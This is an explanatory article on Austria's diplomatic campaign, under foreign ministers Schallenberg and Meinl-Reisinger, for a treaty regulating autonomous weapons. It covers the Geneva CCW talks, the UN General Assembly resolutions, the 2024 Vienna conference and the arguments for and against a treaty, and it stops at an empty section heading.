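# Austrian foreign ministers Schallenberg and Meinl-Reisinger on autonomous weapons

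## What are autonomous weapons, and why does Austria want a treaty on them?

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human action. Campaigners call such weapons "killer robots"; the usual UN term is "lethal autonomous weapons systems". No treaty deals specifically with them. Austria has called for one since 2018, and two foreign ministers have made that demand internationally: Alexander Schallenberg, who took office in June 2019, and Beate Meinl-Reisinger, who succeeded him in March 2025. States have discussed the subject at the UN in Geneva since 2014. A conference there in November 2026 again ended without a mandate to negotiate binding rules, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

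### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Suppose an army wants to use a small attack drone to destroy enemy tanks in a valley. If a pilot steers it by radio, watches the video, picks out a tank and orders the strike, the drone is remotely piloted, and a person has chosen that tank at that moment. The army can also add software that scans the video, marks everything resembling a tank and ranks the marks for an officer, who approves or rejects each one. The software only proposes targets, and the officer decides whether to attack. But an officer with only a few seconds per target may approve whatever the software proposes, a habit specialists call automation bias.

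A drone becomes an autonomous weapon when an army loads the profile of a tank into it, sets a search area and flight time, and launches it with no pilot at the controls. The drone flies a search pattern, compares its sensor readings with the profile and dives at whatever matches. The soldier who launched it knows what kind of object it will hit, but not which vehicle, when, or who will be standing nearby.

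The same airframe can serve in all these ways, so definitions describe what a weapon does rather than list forbidden models. Human Rights Watch's *Resounding Support for a ‘Killer Robots’ Treaty* (2024) describes weapons that select targets and use force "based on sensor processing rather than human inputs". In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Austria used nearly the same test but dropped the word "lethal", arguing that the law of war protects civilians from injury as well as death. Neither definition mentions artificial intelligence, and both arguably cover the guns on warships that fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a sailor, which navies have used for decades. Few governments want to outlaw those guns, so the dispute is about which autonomous weapons to forbid and what limits to put on the rest.

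### Human control and the two tiers

Austria judges whether a weapon is acceptable by meaningful human control, the requirement that a person understand, direct and answer for each use of force. The people using the weapon must know how it works and assess the surroundings in which they will use it. Both factors determine the limits on how long it may operate, over what area, how often it may strike and at what kinds of target. The operator must also foresee the effects well enough to judge them legally and morally. For the tank-hunting drone, the limits might be twenty minutes over an empty valley and a single strike. Over a town, the same settings would probably fail, because the operator could not foresee who would be near the target. Austria wants states to repeat the check whenever the system changes, including through machine learning.

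There is still no agreement on how much human control over autonomous weapons is enough. In *Report on Activities*, a campaign coordinator's record of one Geneva meeting, Wareham (2018) noted that virtually every state that spoke wanted humans to keep control over the use of force. Delegations called that control "meaningful", "appropriate", "necessary" or "significant". The choice of word matters because a government that promises "appropriate" control can decide for itself what is appropriate. Marxsen (2026), in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, found that the concept still needed a sharper definition.

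Austria's proposed treaty follows the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the others. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, would forbid systems that operate without meaningful human control and systems that target people, and would put limits of time and place on everything else. Austria would forbid weapons whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control, and weapons that select and attack persons "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person". This second prohibition is looser than the institute's ban on systems that target people, because a state could argue that its own anti-personnel weapon does not violate their dignity and worth. The tank-hunting drone would remain legal under both versions, within limits, unless its recognition software was so opaque that nobody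 could predict what it would attack.

In 2018 some governments insisted on agreeing on definitions before they negotiated, as the foundation ICT4Peace (2018) reported from Geneva. The Future of Life Institute answers that the negotiators of the cluster munitions treaty left the definition to the end. That precedent is weaker than it sounds, because governments that took part fully in those final negotiations had first endorsed a declaration committing them to a treaty. None of them could use a missing definition as a reason to stall, as a government opposed to any treaty can in Geneva.

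### Geneva, where one state can block

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty with 128 parties and five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. Rules on autonomous weapons could become a sixth protocol, and the way there has several steps:

1. Delegates meet in the Group of Governmental Experts, which has led the talks since 2017, according to Bruun, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. Despite the name, any interested state may attend.
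2. The group tries to agree on a report with recommendations.
3. The parties consider the report at their annual meeting or, every fifth year, at a review conference. They decide whether the group may negotiate or only go on discussing.
4. With a mandate to negotiate, delegates would draft a protocol and the parties would have to adopt it.
5. The protocol would bind only the states that then chose to join it.

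Every step up to the adoption of a text requires consensus, which a UN legal opinion cited in Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) defines as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". One state can therefore block what all the others want, even before they discuss substance. In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the expert group's agenda because its representatives could not travel to Geneva, ostensibly because of sanctions. The group lost two of its five days to procedure and spent the other three in informal sessions with no official standing. The rule also weakens texts that do pass. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), "negotiate" became "elaborate" in November 2026 after Russia objected.

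Requiring consensus still has an advantage. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) lists China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as heavy investors in autonomous weapons, and all six belong to the CCW. A protocol they accepted would cover the armies most likely to use these weapons, and no other route offers that assurance.

### New York, where a majority can pass a resolution

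Every member of the UN General Assembly has one vote, including the many states that never joined the CCW. Sponsors first bring a draft resolution to the First Committee, which handles disarmament. If a majority supports it, the draft goes to the full Assembly for another vote. No single government can block it. But a resolution does not create a treaty or oblige any army to give up a weapon. The Assembly can prepare for a treaty by asking the Secretary-General to collect governments' views or by calling consultations, as it did on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 on the initiative of Austria and its partners. It can also convene a conference to write a treaty.

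Human Rights Watch describes how the Assembly took that last step with nuclear weapons. In 2015, 138 states voted for a working group, which recommended a treaty. In 2016, 123 states voted for a resolution convening a negotiating conference. Delegates met in New York in March 2017 and again in June and July. Under a two-thirds rule, they adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons with one vote against and one abstention. The single vote against would have blocked the treaty under the Geneva rule.

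The drawback was that the nuclear-armed states stayed away from the negotiations and are not bound by the treaty. Human Rights Watch argues that treaties of this kind also put pressure on states that don't join. Its best evidence is the Mine Ban Treaty, which has led to the destruction of more than 55 million mines although China, Russia and the United States never joined. It is much less certain that a treaty on autonomous weapons would have as strong an effect, because those three countries are investing heavily in them.

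Austria works in both the CCW and the UN General Assembly. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, Alexander Kmentt (2026), Austria's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, gave two reasons for not relying on the CCW alone. Too few states belong to it, particularly in Asia, and its experts concentrate on the law of armed conflict, which leaves out proliferation, human rights and international criminal law. Kmentt still hoped that the draft text from Geneva would become the basis for negotiations, and he saw the Assembly's resolutions as a way to tell the expert group that the rest of the world expected results.

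### How Austria came to the subject

Austria first spoke about autonomous weapons at the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013, when it did little more than express interest. It took a firm position on 9 April 2018, when, according to Wareham, it called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. At the time, this term meant weapons without meaningful human control, so the later two-tier proposal extends the demand more than it softens it. Austria was the only European Union member among the 26 states then on Wareham's list of those calling for a ban. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected any new law at the same meeting, and about two dozen other states, most of them European, saw no need for one at that time.

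In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile submitted a working paper to the expert group, formally proposing a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the aim was to ensure meaningful human control over a weapon's "critical functions" of identifying, selecting and attacking a target. A majority of delegates wanted negotiations in 2019, but after talks that ran past 1 a.m. on 1 September, the group kept its existing mandate.

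Austria belonged to the core groups of states behind the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions and the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, and it held a conference in Vienna in the run-up to each. According to Human Rights Watch, all three treaties grew out of frustration with a forum that worked by consensus; for mines and cluster munitions, that forum was the CCW itself. Austrian diplomats so knew from experience that a group of mostly small and medium-sized states could write a treaty without the great powers.

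Austria's record on mines and cluster munitions seems to explain its position better than neutrality, the other usual explanation. Austria has been neutral since 1955 and belongs to no military alliance. In a report to the cabinet in November 2019, Schallenberg called engagement in the UN a pillar of Austria's foreign policy and of its active neutrality. But neutrality alone explains rather little, because Sweden, which was also outside NATO in 2018, was on Wareham's list of states opposed to new law.

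Austria's legal argument is that existing law applies to autonomous weapons but was written for people. In consultations in New York, Austria (2025) maintained that nobody can apply humanitarian law to algorithms without clear guidance on human control, and that only a binding instrument can provide that guidance. Its 2024 submission also warned of an arms race, unintended escalation and sales to armed groups. Another concern was use outside war, for example by police forces, where the CCW is of little help.

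Parliament followed the diplomats on 24 February 2021, when the National Council, the lower house, first requested a ban. Schallenberg had then been in office for more than a year and a half. Two deputies of the governing parties, Ernst-Dziedzic and Kugler (2020), had proposed the motion in *Verbot von autonomen Waffensystemen ohne menschliche Kontrolle*. They argued that a robot cannot weigh whether an attack is proportionate, and that even the best algorithm cannot recognise a soldier who is no longer able to fight. They asked the government to work for a ban in both the First Committee and the CCW, and to keep European Defence Fund money away from such weapons. Nationalrat's *Abstimmung über die Tagesordnungspunkte 37 und 38* (2021) records a unanimous vote. Even supporters of a ban had not settled on the central term. The motion's reasoning translates "meaningful" control as *ausreichend*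 (sufficient), while the request itself demands control that is *umfassend* (comprehensive).

Such a request does not bind the government, but deputies can ask what became of it. Two years later, the Social Democrat Petra Bayr (2023) asked the minister exactly that in *Was wurde aus dem Verbot von autonomen Waffensystemen ohne menschliche Kontrolle?*

### The ministers and their diplomats

Schallenberg, a career diplomat from the conservative People's Party (ÖVP), became foreign minister on 3 June 2019 in a caretaker government of officials. Nine days later he told the National Council that the appointment had come very unexpectedly. His only break from the post was the eight weeks from 11 October to 6 December 2021, when he was chancellor and Michael Linhart ran the foreign ministry. From 10 January 2025 he was chancellor again, on an interim basis, while remaining foreign minister.

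Meinl-Reisinger, a lawyer born in Vienna in 1978, has led the liberal party NEOS since 2018. She became foreign minister on 3 March 2025. ALDE Party's *Austrian liberals take key Ministers in new coalition government* (2025) noted that NEOS entered the federal government for the first time that day, in a coalition with the ÖVP and the Social Democrats. European Forum Alpbach's *Beate Meinl-Reisinger* still listed her as foreign minister in its programme for 2026.

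A foreign minister decides which causes receive time and money, speaks for the country in the General Assembly and invites other governments to conferences, as Schallenberg did for the Vienna conference on autonomous weapons in April 2024. Career diplomats draft the working papers, look for co-sponsors and attend the late-night sessions in Geneva. A cabinet paper from Schallenberg's first day in office shows this division of work on an unrelated subject. In it, he asked the government to have the federal president authorise a delegation led by Ambassador Jan Kickert to a meeting on the law of the sea.

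The most visible of these diplomats on autonomous weapons is Kmentt, one of the architects of the nuclear ban treaty. In April 2026, at a regional security meeting in Asia, he urged governments to attend that November's conference in Geneva. Few governments would support a minister's proposals without this kind of work, which seldom makes the news.

Austria called for a ban on autonomous weapons before Schallenberg became foreign minister. Karin Kneissl, an independent nominated by the far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ), held the post when Austria called for the ban in April 2018 and made its proposal with Brazil and Chile that August. Schallenberg first demanded a ban before the UN General Assembly in September 2019, seventeen months after Austria's initial call.

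## What did Schallenberg argue, and how well does his case hold up?

Schallenberg set out his case most fully at the Vienna conference on autonomous weapons, which he opened on 29 April 2024. In the passages that journalists quoted, he discussed the speed of the technology, made a moral claim about killing, and demanded rules while states can still agree on them.

### The argument in Vienna

Schallenberg warned that "technology is moving ahead with racing speed while politics is lagging behind," at a time when a "ring of fire" stretched from Ukraine through the Middle East to the Sahel. Klare (2024) reports in *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation* that Schallenberg and other participants feared armies could soon deploy autonomous weapons worldwide.

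Schallenberg's moral claim was modest. He said that any loss of life in conflict is one too many, but that the decision about who lives and who dies should at least remain "in the hands of humans and not of machines". The Decoder's *Experts call for swift action against autonomous weapons in "Oppenheimer moment"* has the longest quotations. Taken literally, his sentence would forbid more than Austria proposes to. Austria's proposal would allow, within tight limits, a drone that hunts tanks, even though it also kills their crews and nobody picks those particular soldiers. "Deciding" therefore has to mean that a person sets the limits and can foresee what will happen inside them, rather than that a person chooses each victim.

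Schallenberg said governments had to agree on rules now because "the preventative window for such action is closing." According to heise online's *More speed required in regulating autonomous weapons systems*, he also wanted to keep the software for these weapons out of the hands of terrorists. He seems to have assumed that rules are easier to agree before weapons spread. Phil Twyford, then New Zealand's disarmament minister, had given a reason for this at an earlier Austrian conference in September 2021. He argued that the great military powers were developing these weapons to gain an advantage they would not want to give up, and that once new technology was tied to powerful military and business interests, those interests would resist any rules. *Austria's conference on autonomous weapons offers bold support for a ban* (Acheson and Pytlak, 2021) records both Twyford's remarks and Schallenberg's.

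This is the weakest part of the case, because the precedents Schallenberg liked to cite count against it. He wanted a process like those that led to the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, but states agreed all three bans decades after armies had first used the weapons. States can evidently still agree on rules that late, but by then the weapons have already caused casualties. A better precedent for acting early is the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted before such lasers came into regular use. Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) cited those lasers at the 2021 conference as a case where new rules had brought clarity.

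### How the argument changed between 2020 and 2024

The moral claim was the oldest part of Schallenberg's case. In a General Assembly speech in 2020, he shared the UN Secretary-General's concern about giving "machines the power to decide who lives and who dies", according to Stop Killer Robots. On 24 February 2021, Schallenberg (2021) told the National Council that an algorithm of zeros and ones must not make life-and-death decisions. Robert Laimer, a Social Democrat, had asked for an Austrian law against producing such weapons or moving them through the country. Schallenberg replied that the government wanted to go much further and seek a worldwide ban under international law. He expected a treaty "in einigen Jahren" (in a few years), but more than five years later there is none. His reply also did not really answer Laimer, since Austria could have passed its own law without waiting for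 a treaty.

At the September 2021 conference, which Austria held online, he put more emphasis on technology companies. He warned against technophobia and wanted industry included in the discussions so that politicians would understand what they were regulating. But he said that human control could not be left to industry self-regulation, and that the technological revolution risked "digital dehumanisation" unless people were at its centre.

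By 2023 Schallenberg had made his demand more precise, endorsing the two-tier approach in a written answer to Petra Bayr's parliamentary question (Schallenberg, 2023). He still used the word "ban" in his speeches. In Vienna he again called for a complete ban on weapons that operate without human input, according to Computer Weekly's *Global majority united on multilateral regulation of AI weapons*.

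Schallenberg did not raise autonomous weapons consistently in his yearly speeches to the General Assembly. In September 2021 he named them among the technologies that needed a "human-centric approach", according to a summary by the United Nations (2021). A year later Russia's invasion of Ukraine had displaced the subject. Reaching Critical Will's *UNGA Disarmament Index 2022* (2022) collects every reference to disarmament in that year's debate, and its entry for Austria lists only his remarks on the war and on Russia's nuclear threats. In *Statement by H.E. Mr. Alexander Schallenberg*, Schallenberg (2023) mentioned AI once, as a disruptive technology. In September 2024, five months after the Vienna conference, Schallenberg (2024), in *Statement by H.E. Mr. Alexander Schallenberg*, spoke only of "the rise of artificial intelligence", in a list with climate change and environmental disasters.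 One speech has to cover a whole foreign policy, and his diplomats were pursuing the matter in the First Committee. But the omission is still surprising, because he had just told other governments that time was running out, and the general debate is where a foreign minister shows other countries what he cares about most.

### The "Oppenheimer moment"

Newspapers picked up the line "This is the Oppenheimer moment of our generation" from Vienna. J. Robert Oppenheimer helped to invent the atomic bomb and later advocated controls on the spread of nuclear arms (The Japan Times, 2024). The journal Ethik und Militär interpreted the phrase as a call for urgency and an appeal to political leaders' responsibility. The conference's closing summary, quoted in Dawn, used it for a situation in which geopolitical tensions "threaten to lead a major scientific breakthrough down a very dangerous path".

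The comparison with the 1940s partly holds. Now, as then, people with inside knowledge of the technology are among those warning about it. More than 4,500 AI and robotics scientists had signed a letter against autonomous weapons by 2021, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who wants a ban, gave the keynote speech in Vienna. Rivalry also again pushes great powers to build what they fear the others will build.

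The history is awkward for Schallenberg, though, because Oppenheimer campaigned for international control after the United States had dropped two atomic bombs, and the campaign failed. Oppenheimer's example shows the danger of introducing controls too late, but it offers little guidance on how to agree on them in time.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails because autonomous weapons spread more easily and are harder to inspect. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants to produce, and inspectors can visit plants and count warheads. The software that lets a drone pick its own target can be copied in seconds, and much of it comes from civilian work on image recognition. An inspector looking at a drone in a hangar could not tell whether it will wait for a human order before attacking. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, made a similar point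 at the 2021 conference. She said it was unhelpful to picture a second Cold War arms race, because few states possess nuclear weapons, whereas private companies develop the technology behind autonomous ones and many others can obtain it. Schallenberg distinguished that day between traditional arms dealers and today's technology companies. Three years later he still used the nuclear comparison, presumably because it is easy to understand.

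Cheap software spreads faster than warheads, which makes Schallenberg's call for speed more convincing, but it also makes cheating on a treaty easier and rules on possession nearly impossible to check. Rules on use look more practical. They could set how long a weapon may search, over what area, and what records its operators must keep. A case in Ukraine in July 2026 suggests that investigators can sometimes establish afterwards whether anyone was in control.

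### Autonomous killings in Ukraine

When Schallenberg spoke, nobody could say with confidence whether an autonomous weapon had killed anyone in the war. ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric told the same conference that reports of such use were "difficult to verify definitively" (ICRC, 2024). Two incidents made public in 2026 have changed this. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) described both in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, an opinion piece in favour of a treaty.

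The earlier attack took place about two years before, near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine. Ten drones attacked a field and killed at least two combatants, probably the first people to die in a fully autonomous attack. The account depends heavily on Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who said that AI had identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". A manufacturer has an interest in advertising what its drones can do. The attack is plausible, since the technology existed, but little evidence supports the claim that no person chose the targets.

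Physical evidence supports the second case. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but on the way it hit a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Forensic analysis showed that the drone had no link to a human operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. That is good evidence that the drone was flying on its own, but much weaker evidence of a machine deciding who dies, because it killed the three people by crashing near them rather than by selecting them as targets. The crash does illustrate Austria's worry about weapons whose effects nobody can foresee.

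Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) went further in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. He wrote that autonomous weapons were causing casualties in Ukraine every day, but did not point to particular attacks. Whether this is true depends largely on how autonomous weapons are defined. If a pilot aims a drone at a vehicle and the drone then steers itself through the last few hundred metres of jamming, it is partly autonomous, but a person has selected the target.

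So Schallenberg was right about the trend. Two incidents, one of them poorly documented, do not show that these weapons are widely used in war, but the true number may be much higher because armies rarely explain how a drone found its target. If the weapons are in regular use, the opportunity for prevention that he described has largely passed. The case for a treaty would then have to rest on evidence of harm already done, as the case for banning landmines did.

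### Objections to a treaty

Opponents of new law point out that humanitarian law already binds every army. They argue that the people who launch an autonomous weapon remain responsible for taking precautions beforehand and for what the weapon does. At the 2021 conference, Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI noted that existing law already prohibits autonomous weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or cause unnecessary suffering, and Gisel said much the same of unpredictable weapons.

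Supporters of a treaty mostly accept this but, like Austria, want a binding instrument to clarify how the law applies. Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan, a lawyer on the 2021 panel, said the law already requires human control in the abstract but leaves open what that means in practice. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia illustrate this gap. An attacker must verify targets, but these operators chose a type of target and lost sight of the drone after launch. International criminal law generally requires intent, and nobody appears to have intended to kill those three people.

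The reply is convincing on the need for clearer rules but less convincing on punishment. Castellanos-Jankiewicz warned that even the text the Geneva expert group produced in 2026 would leave operators largely free of liability once jamming has cut them off from a drone. A treaty would have to address this problem explicitly.

A second objection is that autonomy merely extends the delegation on which every army depends, a position taken by Benjamin Tallis of Helsing, a German company that makes AI-guided strike drones. Commanders already leave some targeting decisions to their subordinates' judgement, and machines have long had a share in these decisions too. *Waffensystemautonomie*, published by the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, says autonomy in weapons is neither new nor problematic in itself. It gives the German army's Patriot air-defence system as an example and argues that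 machine speed has long been indispensable against incoming missiles. In the Austrian Parliament, defence minister Klaudia Tanner sided with Schallenberg on the need to act but also praised Israel's nearly automatic Iron Dome.

But a soldier can ask what an order means, refuse an unlawful one, notice that the situation has changed and stand trial afterwards. A drone can do none of this, so the person who launches it has to supply whatever judgement the attack requires. The air-defence examples also give the objection little support. Patriot fires at missiles and aircraft in a watched piece of sky, where its crew can foresee fairly well what it will hit. Someone who sends an attack drone to search a town for an hour can't foresee this as well. The comparison with delegation is a good argument against banning all autonomy, which Austria does not propose, but a poor one against limits.

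Blanchard criticizes the debate rather than a treaty as such. He argues that a "ban or bust" mentality has reduced it to whether states will negotiate a binding treaty, although governments are weighing many other options. They differ on how strict rules should be, whether to cover human rights as well as the law of war, and whether to move all at once or in small steps. Political declarations and guidance on existing law can also influence armies and help prepare for a treaty. The United States and the United Kingdom prefer voluntary limits of this kind, such as the American declaration of November 2023, which accepts autonomous weapons "within a responsible human chain of command and control".

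Schallenberg's talk of a worldwide ban probably fed this mentality. His two-tier proposal was more flexible, but he insisted that the rules be binding. The record of non-binding measures partly supports him. In 2019 the Geneva group agreed on guiding principles which affirm that humanitarian law applies and that humans remain responsible, yet states were still arguing over the basics seven years later. Nakamitsu also said in Vienna that voluntary measures would not be sufficient. Blanchard is right, though, that a declaration need not hinder a treaty, and a government that holds out for binding rules may end up with neither.

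The hardest objection to answer is that rivals would not comply. At the UN-backed Internet Governance Forum, speakers worried that democracies might fall behind authoritarian states that lack the same scruples, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #79 Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In April 2024 a deputy told the Austrian Parliament that states able to build and use such weapons have a clear military advantage. In Ukraine, for example, jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone, but an autonomous drone needs no link and keeps flying. Cheap autonomous drones can also make up for a shortage of soldiers.

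Schallenberg's allies offered two replies in Vienna. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said that a treaty would not stop anyone from developing defences against autonomous weapons. Spoljaric argued, much as Human Rights Watch does, that weapons treaties save lives even when some states stay out. Neither reply fully answers the objection, because an army under attack wants to hit back as well as defend itself, and states are more likely to leave weapons treaties when a neighbour looks dangerous. For example, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and early 2026 because of Russia.

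The two-tier approach gives a better answer than either of them because an army would have to give up less. Ukraine could still send autonomous drones against tanks and artillery inside a defined stretch of front. It would have to give up unpredictable weapons and at least some of those that target people, even if Russia kept using both. Whether a government at war would accept that depends on how much those weapons matter in battle, and there is little public evidence on this so far.

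## What did Austria do under Schallenberg to bring a treaty closer?

When Schallenberg took office, Austria's joint proposal with Brazil and Chile for a mandate to negotiate a treaty was stalled in Geneva. His ministry first tried to advance the Geneva talks. From 2022 it also looked for support in other parts of the UN, where a single government could not block the effort.

### Help for Geneva, and a first move beyond it

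On the afternoons of 15 and 16 September 2021, the Austrian Foreign Ministry held an online conference called "Safeguarding Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems". It had a high-level opening and three panels on law, ethics and security. According to the ministry's *LAWS Conference 2021* (2021), the aim was to help the expert group, which was due to send recommendations to a CCW review conference later that year.

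Acheson and Pytlak recorded differing views on how to proceed. Belgium, which then chaired the expert group, called the CCW the right forum, and Twyford wanted to give it every possible chance. A speaker on the ethics panel urged like-minded countries to start a process elsewhere if the CCW failed. Schallenberg hoped for the first step in a longer process towards a treaty.

The conference did not lead to progress in the Geneva talks. *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons* (2022), by the British campaign group Article 36, described both 2021 and 2022 as years without progress there. Austria still kept submitting working papers: one on ethics with a group of seven states in 2021, one with a group of 23 states in 2022, and its own list of possible treaty elements in March 2023.

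In autumn 2022 Austria and Panama took the subject to the UN Human Rights Council. The draft resolution, *Human rights implications of new and emerging technologies in the military domain* (2022), had six sponsors, none of them then a Council member. The Council adopted it by consensus on 7 October, commissioning a study from its advisory committee that was due three years later.

Consensus was easy to reach because the draft required so little. It does not contain the words "autonomous weapons", and the only firm task it sets is writing the study. Schallenberg later told parliament that the text explicitly required that a human always make the decision to use force. That was an exaggeration. The sponsors had merely stressed "the importance of human decision-making over the use of force", and only in the preamble.

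Two weeks later, on 21 October 2022, Kmentt, then the ministry's director for disarmament, addressed the First Committee on behalf of 70 governments. Kimball (2022), in *U.S. Joins Call for Limits on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, pointed to the most surprising of these, the United States. France and the United Kingdom were also among the 70. All three had rejected any new law in Geneva four years earlier.

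Austria accepted vague wording to get 70 states to sign the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). The signatories called for "appropriate rules and measures, such as principles, good practices, limitations and constraints", which a voluntary code of conduct would satisfy. They also wanted "appropriate" rather than "meaningful" human control. But they acknowledged growing agreement on the two-tier approach, which was new for some of them. Article 36 thought the wording mattered less than who had signed, because treaty supporters and sceptical NATO members had agreed to a common statement. Austria also knew from the list of signatories which states to approach when it wanted votes.

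### The first General Assembly resolution

A year later, on 12 October 2023, Austria and 26 other states submitted the General Assembly's first draft resolution on autonomous weapons, and 16 more states joined them as sponsors, according to the UN General Assembly's record of the draft. The First Committee held 11 separate votes on individual provisions before it approved the whole text on 1 November by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against, according to a UN press release reproduced in the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023).

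The full Assembly adopted it on 22 December as resolution 78/241, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. In the Assembly's roll call, 26 states did not vote, including five of the resolution's sponsors, so the lower total does not mean that support had fallen sharply in seven weeks.

In this resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments, the Red Cross, campaigners, scientists and industry and to report back in 2024. It also put the subject on its next agenda and named the Geneva expert group as the main place for the work. Stop Killer Robots regretted in *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) that the resolution did not call for negotiations. The United States could vote yes without giving up its opposition to a treaty. The 152 votes therefore show how many governments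 wanted the discussion to continue, but they are weak evidence of how many would sign a treaty.

Still, states outside the CCW could now put their views on record, and opponents in Geneva could no longer keep the subject to themselves.

### The Vienna conference of April 2024

Austria timed its largest event for the months when governments were writing their submissions. On 29 and 30 April 2024, more than 1,000 people, including delegates from 144 states, met in Vienna's Hofburg palace. Austria described it as the largest gathering on autonomous weapons so far. Costa Rica, Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone had already hosted regional conferences. Stop Killer Robots, the Austrian Red Cross and the peace organisation PAX arranged a forum for campaigners on the eve of the Vienna meeting, according to Article 36's *Vienna Conference*.

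Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) lists Schallenberg among the opening speakers, followed by Giuseppe Francone for the Holy See and then Tallinn. Schallenberg next joined Spoljaric and Bangladesh's foreign minister, Hasan Mahmud, on a panel on whether humans were losing control. Nakamitsu and the foreign ministers of Albania, Costa Rica and Sierra Leone also spoke, and Pope Francis sent a message. Expert panels followed, and on the second day governments and other participants made statements.

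In the closing summary, Austria found a "strong convergence" on the two-tier approach, which would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with international law or are ethically unacceptable. Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* (2024) also quotes the summary as saying that "Human control must prevail in the use of force" and calling the targeting of people "a most pressing ethical issue". The summary affirmed "our strong commitment" to work urgently for an international legal instrument.

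Only Austria had certainly made that commitment, because it appeared in a chair's summary, which the host writes and nobody else has to approve. The Austrian Foreign Ministry (2024) had announced in the programme that the chair would produce a document "outlining the main points", which Austria would send to the Secretary-General. The United States and the United Kingdom attended, but the summary did not commit them to anything. When states negotiate a declaration instead, each can insist on changes or refuse to join. The result is usually weaker than its sponsors would like, but other governments can hold every participant to it.

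Klare, who covered the conference for the Arms Control Association, found almost universal agreement that using these weapons without persistent human control would be unlawful and immoral. Participants disagreed on what form the rules should take. Most governments, including Brazil, Egypt, Germany, Mexico, Pakistan and South Africa, supported negotiations on a treaty. Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States considered the CCW the most appropriate forum for further talks. Several countries in this second group have large arms industries, and every country in the group had a veto in Geneva.

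Alexander Hoppenbrouwers, then a research intern at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), argued that Austria had organised the meeting to push states to break with the existing discussions. VCDNP's *The Way Forward on Autonomous Weapons after the Vienna Conference* (2024) summarises this view. If that was the aim, the next resolution showed that Austria had not achieved it.

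### The second resolution, with fewer sponsors

In its submission to the Secretary-General, Austria had called 2026 an appropriate date for concluding a treaty. The draft resolution it submitted with 15 partners on 18 October 2024 was far more cautious. The sponsors noted the Secretary-General's repeated calls for a binding instrument but did not call for one themselves. They proposed two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025, open to all states, the Red Cross and civil society. The UN General Assembly adopted the text on 2 December as resolution 79/62, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). The consultations had to take place "in full complementarity with" the Geneva group's mandate, and the group was to finish its work preferably by the end of 2025.

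| | Resolution 78/241 (2023) | Resolution 79/62 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | 43 | 28 |
| NATO members among the sponsors | 15 | 3 |
| First Committee: yes, no, abstaining | 164, 5, 8 | 161, 3, 13 |
| General Assembly: yes, no, abstaining | 152, 4, 11 | 166, 3, 15 |
| Votes against in the Assembly | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Main result | Report on states' views | Two days of consultations |

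The Assembly vote was partly progress, as India moved from no to abstention and Mali from no to yes. But 19 of the previous year's 43 sponsors are missing from the UN General Assembly's list, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. Belgium, Croatia and Norway were the only NATO members that remained as sponsors. Brazil was the most important new sponsor.

The UN General Assembly's roll call shows that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine, which had all voted yes in 2023, now abstained. It doesn't record their reasons, but Ukraine was at war and the other five border Ukraine, Russia or Belarus, so they probably did not want to encourage limits on weapons they might need. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) pointed out that many of the abstaining states were investing heavily in military AI. But Finland, which also has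 a long border with Russia, voted yes.

The text was originally stronger. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) blamed a few unnamed "highly-militarised states" for demanding cuts. Kmentt also regretted the result, telling Klare (2024) in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* that he would have liked more than two days and a clearer focus on regulation. Austria's supporters rarely mention this drawback of working by majority. A sponsor that could win with only its closest allies will still soften a text to keep the important military powers on board, because rules that those powers ignore are worth much less.

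### Questions from parliament

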